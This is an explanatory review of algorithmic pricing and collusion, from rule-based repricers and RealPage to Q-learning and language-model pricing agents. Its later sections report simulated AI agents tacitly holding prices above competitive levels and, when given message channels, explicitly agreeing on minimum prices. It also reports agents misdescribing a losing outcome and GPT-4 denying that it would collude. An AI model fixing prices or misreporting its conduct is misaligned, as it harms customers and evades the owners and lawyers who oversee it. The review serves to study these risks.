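Musolff studied sellers on Amazon whose repricers periodically reset their prices upward. Before Ann and Ben made their agreement, their programs undercut each other from $10 to $5 in twelve and a half hours and stayed there. If Ann instead sets her program to return to $10 every midnight, Ben's program, which still charges 10 cents less than the cheapest rival, follows her to $9.90, and the price starts to fall again. The poster then costs about $6.30 on average over the day, instead of $5. Ann loses a few sales at midnight, when hardly anyone is shopping, and Ben doesn't change his settings.

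Underpricing is a less convincing explanation for a pattern like this. A price that doubles at the same time every night, with no change in costs, looks like the result of a rule, but it doesn't show an agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim also doubt that these studies apply to RealPage, whose software does more than react to competitors' prices.

### Separating shared information from coordination

RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 offered a possible test of coordination. If users of the same program coordinate, combining two large groups of users should raise rents, especially where the groups had been similar in size. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. Users may not have been coordinating, but RealPage also kept the two programs and their databases separate, so the purchase may not have combined the groups in practice. *Key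 Findings*, from a UC Berkeley School of Information project that used statistical models to predict rents, also associates RealPage's software with higher rents but says it is unclear whether coordination was the cause.

A newer approach is to work out how much of a rent increase better information could explain. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues propose calculating the full range of costs that landlords could have if they were competing, whatever information they shared. If competition could produce the observed rents only with implausible costs, shared information can't be the whole explanation. This would help answer the common defence that the software merely tells landlords more about the market.

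Local bans may provide a cleaner test. San Francisco's ban took effect on 14 October 2024 and covers software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents (San Francisco Rent Board, *New law prohibits algorithmic devices used to set rents in San Francisco*). RealPage soon announced it would stop using such data for recommendations in the city (Shelterforce, *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software*, 2025). Landlords there could presumably keep using the rest of the software. Other cities followed at different times, including Philadelphia in February 2025 and Minneapolis in March 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws*, 2026).

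A researcher could compare buildings that used the software with similar buildings that didn't, before and after each ban, and make the same comparison in cities without a ban. If the pooled data had helped landlords coordinate, a ban should lower the users' rents relative to the non-users' and fill more of the users' apartments, especially where many landlords had used the same program. If the data had only improved forecasts, the users' rents should follow the market more slowly after a ban, ending up too low in a boom and too high in a slump. The comparison needs cities without a ban because landlords who never used the software would probably lower their rents too once their competitors did.

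The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) blamed the bans for rising rents, citing year-over-year increases of 7.3 percent in New York City and 16.9 percent in San Francisco. This is possible under Doane and colleagues' theory that landlords compete harder when they can see one another's vacancies. But both cities are short of housing, and the figures don't show how much rents would have risen without a ban.

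## How can learning algorithms keep prices high without communicating?

The economists who studied German petrol stations could see the prices but not the software. In a simulated market, researchers can see both, and they can make sure the sellers never communicate. Learning algorithms in these simulations have often charged prices above the competitive level. Researchers disagree about why, and the usual test for collusion depends on one of the disputed explanations.

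### How much patience a high price requires

Suppose two sellers set their prices once a round, and each earns $50 a round while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $90 in that round. The other then cuts its price too, and both earn the competitive profit of $20 in every later round.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the seller values later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ. A dollar earned in the next round is worth δ dollars today, a dollar in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. A profit of $1 in every round is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The seller does at least as well by keeping the high price if

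50/(1 − δ) ≥ 90 + 20δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 50 ≥ 90 − 70δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If δ is 0.5, the high price is worth $100 and undercutting is worth $110. If δ is 0.9, the high price is worth $500 and undercutting is worth $270.

Most firms are patient enough. A seller that values next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's, and sets a new price every day, has a δ of about 0.9997. But the condition shows only that a high price can last once both sellers charge it. The low price that earns $20 a round is stable too, because neither seller gains by raising its price alone. Trod and GB eye moved from low prices to high ones by emailing each other. A program that can't communicate would have to reach high prices by trial and error.

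To measure how far sellers get, economists use the profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the two sellers could each earn at most $50 by acting as a monopoly, a seller that earns $44 has an index of (44 − 20)/(50 − 20) = 0.8.

### The Q-learning experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each firm sold its own version of a product, which cost 1 to make. If the firms charged p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who bought from the first firm was

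e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Under this formula, known as logit demand, a cheaper firm attracts more customers but never all of them. At the competitive price of about 1.47, each firm sells to 47 percent of customers. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, each sells to 36 percent but makes roughly 50 percent more profit.

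The programs used Q-learning, a method from 1989 in which a program keeps a table of estimates. The table had a column for each of 15 possible prices and a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period. Each of its 3,375 cells held an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updated one cell:

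new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. This example uses α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the profits from the earlier one. If a cell holds 900, the seller earns 50, and the best estimate in the next row is 1,000, the new estimate is 0.85 × 900 + 0.15 × (50 + 950) = 915.

A program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tried one at random. At first all its choices were random, and by the end almost none were. It received both firms' latest prices and its own profit, but no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

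Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took about 850,000 periods on average. The profit-gain index was between 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the settings, and 0.85 in the version they studied most closely. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or placed little value on future profits, they priced much closer to the competitive level.

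Most economists call high prices collusion only if sellers also have a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts, as in the $50 example. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues made one trained program undercut the other for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded with a price of about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned on their own to punish price cuts.

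Other researchers soon found high prices in related settings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites Klein's work on sellers that take turns setting prices, Hansen and colleagues' study of simpler algorithms, and a follow-up by Calvano's group in which sellers observed the market imperfectly.

### Did the programs learn to punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found the same high prices and the same response to a forced cut. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other program cut its price in response, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then returned to their earlier level. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same pattern earlier.

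Cartel members have no reason to punish a partner for charging more, and Epivent and Lambin knew of no human cartel that did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a simpler explanation. In 914 of their pairs, the programs' strategies led back to the same resting prices from every starting point, so prices would have returned to those levels after any disturbance. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) had raised a similar doubt.

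Calvano and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which seemed odd if they were merely returning to their usual prices. But most pairs of prices had rarely come up late in training, and the programs' responses to those pairs followed no clear pattern. The programs could therefore pass through low prices on the way back for no strategic reason.

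Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained program with a simple opponent that charged a high price until a rival undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it. This suggests that they had not learned a general response to threats, although they may have done badly partly because the opponent was new to them.

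High prices are also unlikely to last if a firm could earn much more by replacing its program. In the original experiment, firms seemed to have little to gain from doing so. In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged, and the average loss from not responding optimally was only 0.2 percent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reached a very different figure. They stopped the programs from learning and calculated the most profitable long-run strategy against each one. On average it earned 17.5 percent more than the program's own strategy, even though a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They believe the figures differ because the earlier measure considered only a single price change followed by a return to the old strategy. Longer training also explains some of the difference. When they trained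 five pairs until their strategies stabilised, as Calvano's group had done, the potential gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are a small sample, but a competent rival could still be expected to find a gain of that size.

The programs probably didn't learn the value of undercutting because they had mostly stopped experimenting. Early in training, a program tries undercutting while its rival is choosing prices at random, so it learns little about what undercutting would earn against a rival that has settled on a high price. By the time the rival has settled, the program hardly ever tries anything new. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that firms keep their prices high because they never learn the value of undercutting.

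Results from changing the learning method support this explanation. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites evidence that Q-learning programs do not collude if they experiment enough. It also finds little sign that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

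Customers pay the same high price whether sellers fear punishment for undercutting or have failed to notice that a price cut would be profitable. If they have missed a profitable cut, a seller that buys a better program will find it and undercut its rivals. Even with a better program, a seller would have no reason to undercut if the threat of punishment really made it unprofitable.

### Slow training and unfamiliar rivals

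If a period lasts an hour, 850,000 periods take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But a program trained against one rival will meet a different one in the real market. When the researchers matched their trained programs with new rivals, the profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The index then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, which would still be several years of hourly prices.

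Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with new partners after learning had been turned off. Their index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. This setup may be closer to how firms would use such programs, since *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) argues that learning in a live market is probably infeasible. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that high prices also didn't last when a trained Q-learning program faced a language-model agent.

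Algorithms that learn faster seem to coordinate less reliably. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a method that estimates the value of many similar prices at once instead of updating one cell of a table. Some pairs of sellers reached stable high prices within about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices are set hourly. But the average profit-gain index was only about 0.3, lower than the score of about 0.4 that sellers would have gotten by choosing prices at random.

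A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of Frick's tests. This is weak evidence of punishment, because the figure had been 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and a seller had little to gain by cutting. But the profitable cuts raised profit by at most 1 percent. Frick also mentions another algorithm that exceeded an index of 0.8 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. It charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could easily have undercut it.

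The original experiment also gave both sellers the same kind of program, which may have made coordination easier. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let each seller choose what type of trained program to use and how quickly it should adapt to a new rival. When the sellers had equal costs, each family of algorithms had at least one equilibrium with high prices, so a seller could sensibly choose a program that helped keep prices high. When costs differed, high prices were much less common. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.71 even with a large cost difference, but their sellers could not respond by choosing a different program.

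Luo and colleagues found no credible threats, meaning punishments that a seller would want to carry out, in any pair of trained programs. If programs keep prices high in real markets, they may do it without punishing.

### High prices between sellers that can't see each other

In the earlier example, two sellers each earn $50 when both charge the high price and $20 when both charge the low one. Suppose neither can see the other's price, and each seller's program records only what its own prices have earned. If both programs happen to try the low price at the same times, each will record $50 for the high price and $20 for the low one. Both will settle on the high price, because neither will have recorded the $90 that a low price earns while the other seller's price is high. Banchio and Mantegazza call a related process "spontaneous coupling".

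Coupling should be stronger when the same programs keep meeting. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this with four Q-learning sellers in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. In some runs each seller kept one partner throughout, and in others the experimenters repeatedly reshuffled the pairs. Keeping the same partner raised the profit-gain index during training in all twenty comparisons, by 0.27 on average.

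In half of the runs, the programs could not see their rival's prices, so they could not have punished a price cut. Keeping the same partner raised prices in those runs too, and the effect lasted to the end of training. In the runs with visible prices, the effect had largely disappeared by then. Arslan and colleagues had planned the main comparison in advance but not this one, so it needs repeating. Their evidence is consistent with coupling but doesn't establish it.

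Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, argue that software that ignores rivals' prices would be a poor choice for a firm. They modelled sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales data, either with or without their rivals' prices. When all the sellers ignored their rivals and gradually stopped experimenting, prices could settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. When they kept experimenting, prices became competitive. A seller that took rivals' prices into account earned more than one that didn't, and once every seller did so, prices were competitive again. But each seller in the model maximises only its next period's revenue, so none could learn the kind of long-term strategy that Calvano's group was looking for.

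### Regret and the seller that never reacts

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that prices can stay high even when neither seller makes a threat or could do noticeably better by switching algorithms. Their result depends on the idea of regret.

A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price in every round, assuming its rival's prices had stayed the same:

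regret = (total profit from the best fixed price) − (total profit actually earned)

Suppose the sellers who earn $50 each keep their high price for 100 rounds, making $5,000 each. If one seller had undercut the same rival prices every round, it would have made $9,000, so its regret is $4,000, or $40 a round. This calculation leaves out how the rival would have reacted.

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets a stricter standard. If it had replaced any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price, it would not have earned noticeably more on average. A seller that did as well overall as it would have with any fixed price could still fail this standard if, for example, it would have earned more by charging $8 on every day it charged $9. Earlier work by Hartline and others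 had shown that prices become competitive when two competing sellers both use no-swap-regret algorithms.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens if only one seller does. Suppose Eve and Finn each offer a product that costs nothing to make. Each day, one customer who will pay up to $10 buys the cheaper product. Prices are in whole dollars. If Eve and Finn competed for a single day, the price would be $1 or $2.

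Eve tosses a coin each morning and charges $10 or $5, regardless of what Finn does. Finn uses a no-regret algorithm, which gradually finds his best response. At $4 he would sell every day and earn $4 a day. At $9 he would sell only on Eve's $10 days but earn $4.50 a day on average, so he settles on $9. Eve sells at $5 on the other days and averages $2.50 a day. The customer pays $7 on average.

Eve could earn more by spreading her prices over a wider range. In the best fixed mixture that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated, the two sellers earn almost the same amount and the customer pays about 74 percent of the monopoly price. If Finn's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm. Even if Eve doesn't find the best mixture, the researchers proved that any strategy that earns her at least as much as choosing prices at random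 will keep prices well above the competitive level, although the minimum they could prove is much lower than 74 percent of the monopoly price.

The result applies to two sellers and a fixed number of customers, and the learning seller must be able to work out what other prices would have earned. Within those limits, it is a serious problem for a test that looks for punishment. If an investigator forced Finn to cut his price for a day, Eve would keep tossing her coin. If the investigator forced Eve to cut hers, Finn's algorithm would hardly change, because one day adds little to a long history. The investigator would find no punishment, even though the customer would still be paying $7.

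The same test can also give a false positive. A seller may cut its price after a rival does simply because a lower price is now more profitable. When Arslan and colleagues forced price cuts that the rival could see, this ordinary response accounted for a third to a half of what had looked like punishment.

A regret calculation would flag Eve, because she could have charged $8 every day against Finn's steady $9 and earned $8 instead of $2.50, a regret of $5.50 a day. She may still be acting sensibly, since Finn's algorithm would soon learn to undercut a regular price of $8. His algorithm's ordinary learning gives her a reason not to cut her price, much as Dan's hourly program gave Cara one, though neither program contains a threat.

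Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports a disagreement about what regulators should do. Jason Hartline would allow only no-swap-regret pricing algorithms and has helped develop a way to audit them without seeing their code. He calls collusion "a two-way thing" and doesn't think cases like Eve's qualify. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, pointed out that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

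Even Hartline's preferred algorithms are not fully independent. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) proved that in some games a no-swap-regret algorithm facing another common type of learner can't avoid generating useful information. If two programs tend to raise their prices on the same days, for example, each program's own price is a clue to the other's. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a rule against every implicit exchange of information would also forbid algorithms that compete properly. Their argument applies less to a ban on pooling landlords' private lease records, because a program can learn from its own results without those records.

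## Do language-model agents coordinate on prices?

The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment took about 850,000 rounds to settle on high prices. Pricing agents that run on language models have reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, and sometimes within fifteen, presumably because the models had already been trained on a great deal of writing about business. When researchers let such agents send messages, the agents also proposed and accepted prices in plain English. All these results come from simulations and vary widely with the model, the instructions and the information each agent receives.

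### The first experiment

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 into the simulated market that Calvano's group had used, where the competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, so the model is now several generations old.

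A language model retains nothing between requests, so each agent received a new prompt every round containing its instructions, the product's cost, the results of the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. The agent then explained its reasoning, rewrote its notes and set a price. It could see the rival's past prices but not the demand formula, and the prompt did not mention that the rival was also a program. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

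The researchers gave every agent the same main task, to maximise the user's long-run profit, and ended the instructions in one of two ways. In the first version, they told the agent to explore many strategies but "not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive strategies as well, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned coordination.

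Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. The first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. With the second, the price averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the sellers' profits give a profit-gain index of about 0.55.

When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials, so they did not lack the information in the second prompt. But the prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't show which phrase lowered the price. When two competing sellers had different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm that compared its results with its rival's might therefore switch to that prompt, although prices would probably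 stay above the competitive level.

Wording also affected profits in auctions. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for an item that both valued equally, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. Competition should drive both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often averaged a profit of 0.6 percent of the item's value, while those reminded that lower bids are cheaper averaged 11.5 percent.

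In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing game with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, and the profit-gain index works out to about 0.43. This far more capable model still priced well above the competitive level, though it captured less of the possible gain than GPT-4 had.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

The agents' plans may help explain why prices stayed high. The researchers split the plans from the GPT-4 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60 percent came from agents given the first prompt, the one that led to higher prices.

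A model's written reasons may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they do. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about 4 cents. Both treatments erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

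Four cents is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars seems to be one of several causes, as the researchers also say.

The researchers also looked for punishment in the prices. With the first prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. The researchers consider this consistent with a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes low ones. But under this demand formula, a seller maximizing only its current-round profit would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price about 4 cents. Although the agents wrote about price wars, their cuts were too small to start one.

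### Patience

A firm can tell its agent how much to value future profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this by prompting each agent with a discount factor, the measure of patience in the two-seller example above. The agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, in a market with the same demand formula. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

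Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at a price of $1.80. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at the competitive price of $1.47. With one agent of each type, the average price was $1.62.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that differences in patience disrupt coordination. However, the $1.62 result is close to the midpoint between the other two, so the outcome may depend only on the sellers' average patience and not on the difference between them.

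The same test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, run five times for each combination, produced more extreme prices. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one averaged $2.00, also above the monopoly price, so any fragility in coordination between unlike agents did not help customers here. Two impatient agents charged only $1.05, although either could have earned more immediately by raising its price. The agents followed the general direction of their instructions but did not price very well.

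Fish and colleagues also tested a vaguer instruction, changing the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. GPT-4's average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than with the unmodified prompt. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more.

### What the agents could see

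In the DeepSeek experiment, hiding the rival's past prices from one agent lowered the average price from $1.80 to $1.58. The paper presents this as support for the government's case against RealPage, which concerned shared data. The comparison is loose because the experiment hid a rival's posted prices, which sellers in most markets can look up, while RealPage's clients pooled records that nobody else could see. The researchers also did not test hiding past prices from both agents, so it is unclear whether prices fell because the agents had unequal information or because one of them had too little.

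Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied the information more systematically. Competition was stronger in their main market than in the earlier ones, because the products were identical and every customer bought from the cheapest seller. A seller could win the whole market by undercutting the others by the smallest possible amount, so competition should push the price almost down to cost.

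The researchers compared two ways to set up a firm's agent. In one, as in the GPT-4 experiment, the agent saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every round. When both sellers used this setup, prices stayed high and customers received only 15 percent of the total gains from trade. In the other, cheaper setup, the agent saw a summary of its own results but not the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds it gave a set of probabilities, and a program drew each round's price from them. When both sellers used this setup, customers received 95 percent of the gains.

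Bichler and colleagues tested which differences mattered by changing them one at a time in a market like the GPT-4 one, with five runs for each version. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the rise above the competitive price, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further.

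However, hiding the prices did not always restore competition. In one run, an agent with the full history faced another that could see only its own results. The first repeatedly returned to a high price, and the second learned from its own results that it could still sell at high prices. The second agent usually charged slightly less and earned 71 percent of the profits in the last 100 rounds. The market price averaged $0.26, compared with a competitive level of at most about $0.13 and a maximum of $0.36. When both agents could see prices, they settled near the maximum within about 45 rounds. These results come from one run each, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

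In another single run, the language-model agent faced a simpler rival, a fixed rule that raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after failing to. From the third round, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Tied prices split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so the rule raised its price again and the agent followed. Both reached the maximum price in round 21 and stayed there. The rule could not have agreed to anything, and its owner might have thought it a sensible way to find out what customers would pay.

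Firms could want these agents even if prices stay low. The cheaper arrangement earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profits over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. But one fast learner that could work out what every price would have earned priced just below a language-model agent's high prices and took 71 percent of the profits.

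### Same model or different models

Copies of the same language model can make the same choice without communicating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Sales agents running the same model might likewise choose the same price without signaling to each other.

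*Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Jun Yeong Lee, shows this happening. In September 2026, Lee ran markets with four sellers, using cheap versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. The models had their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and their prompt was a shortened form of the first GPT-4 prompt. In every run, all the Gemini agents opened at $3.00 and all the Claude agents at $2.50.

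With four sellers, the competitive price in this market is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds of 20 runs for each combination.

| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
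| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

The GPT sellers show why profits alone can mislead. Their index was negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. This left customers worse off than under a cartel, without benefiting the sellers.

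Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where the agents matched each other's mistake of staying at the opening price of $3.00. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Claude and Gemini together captured more of the possible gain than either did in a single-model market. Markets with Gemini tended to end with higher prices because Gemini started highest and stopped cutting early. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, and that difference was statistically significant on just one of two tests after adjusting for the number of comparisons. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites a two-seller study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models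 from different companies coordinated about as much as pairs of the same model.

In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents held prices up, but the DeepSeek agents profited more. Gemini agents averaged $1.85 and DeepSeek agents $1.79, and that 6-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini only 0.59. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents did so 18 percent of the time.

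This revives the dispute about Q-learning. When three sellers charge the monopoly price of $2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from $0.20 to $0.34 a round by cutting its price to $1.50. Rivals reacted so slowly that a seller that made this cut would probably have earned more for a while. High prices seem to have lasted in these markets because the agents stopped experimenting, not because they expected punishment. A more capable model might find the profitable cut, or it might foresee how rivals would respond and keep its price high. Lee tested only the cheapest models, so we can't tell which from his results.

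Pairing models of different ability did not help customers in the DeepSeek experiment. A larger and a smaller model took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the larger one, but ended at nearly the same price, $1.78.

### When agents could send messages

The agents described so far could communicate only through prices. When other researchers gave agents a chat channel, the agents' behaviour looked much more like what the poster sellers did by email.

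Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents began coordinating almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would sell what.

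The company also reports that the agents colluded after it removed the private channel. Its evidence is that they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. This is much weaker evidence, because competition can also produce identical prices. If the wholesale price is $10 and customers buy from the cheapest seller, competing sellers would all end up charging about $10.01. Matching at $15 would suggest coordination, but Anthropic does not report the price level or the margins, so the second result could be coordination or ordinary competition. It also does not report the number of runs for either version.

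A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a larger test of communication. Three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded for eight rounds. The price of each trade was the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents could message one another, but the prompt allowed them to stay silent and did not suggest any use for the messages.

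With each of the 13 models tested, most of them released in 2025, sellers in some games tried to set minimum prices or take turns winning. A Grok 4 agent, for example, sent the other sellers a message listing what price each should ask in the next round, followed by "Agree?" OpenAI's o3 model scored each game's records from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4.

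These percentages probably overstate the amount of price-fixing. In some games sellers could message only buyers, not each other, and o3 still gave high scores. In one of these, a Claude Opus 4 agent arranged with a buyer to ask $40 against a bid of $64, so that they would trade at $52. That may break an auction's rules, but a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is not a cartel. The post also doesn't measure how much the messages raised prices. The prompt told each agent that it was purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have discouraged the models from considering whether their messages were lawful.

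Even so, the quoted messages between sellers are hard to explain as anything but attempts to fix prices. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment with Vending-Bench, in which language models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Andon Labs, the company behind it, found that the models colluded through the available means of communication.

Agents that can communicate do not always cooperate, however. In another of Anthropic's games, agents could earn more by cooperating but had an incentive to betray one another. Although they could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. Similar behavior among agents can break up an arrangement as well as support one.

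Agents have also divided a market without talking. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms run by GPT models could each sell two goods. Each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. This looks like an agreement to divide customers, but a large enough cost advantage would produce the same result under competition.

### From simulations to real markets

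These markets are much simpler than real ones. They had between two and eight sellers, each usually offering one product at a constant, known cost. After every round, each agent received an exact account of its sales and profits. But GPT-4 agents still charged high prices even when Fish and colleagues made demand fluctuate at random or gave one seller a better product.

More sellers should make coordination harder, and the DeepSeek experiment partly supports this. Two patient agents charged $1.80, three charged $2.00 (exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge) and four charged $1.63. Five had not settled after 1,000 rounds and were at about $1.51. The competitive price also falls as sellers are added. The formula that gives $1.47 for two sellers gives about $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, so four sellers were still 23 percent above the competitive price and five were 15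 percent above. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that five sellers barely exceeded the competitive price, but it uses the two-seller price of $1.47 for every group.

No new seller entered these markets. In a real market, high prices attract newcomers, and a newcomer could undercut agents that had stopped responding to price cuts. Repricing rules like Ann and Ben's can return to a high price once the newcomer sells out, but a newcomer with plenty of stock would stay in the market.

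The simulations also gave agents the highest price they could charge, which may have made coordination easier. In Bichler and colleagues' main market, that maximum was the monopoly price, so two agents that simply chose the highest price on the list would have appeared to collude perfectly. Real sellers have to find out what customers will pay, and rivals may reach different answers.

Nobody supervised the simulated agents either. A real firm might have a manager who rejects odd prices or a lawyer who reads the messages. Bichler and colleagues note that in some commercial designs, the agent prepares price changes for a person to approve. An owner would learn little by only questioning the model. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Another safeguard is to instruct the agent not to coordinate, but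 trials of such instructions have had mixed results.

Some firms already use language models to set prices. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, and that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, uses a language model for pricing. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop. None of these examples shows competing agents coordinating. In January 2026, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* explained that it used experiments because such systems were too new to have produced enough public data.

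The closest field evidence is about AI pricing in general. Adams and colleagues, whom Fish and colleagues cite, found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster. Most of that period was before the commercial use of language models, and markups would also rise without coordination if the software had only corrected prices that were too low.

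## What evidence can tell coordination from competition among agents?

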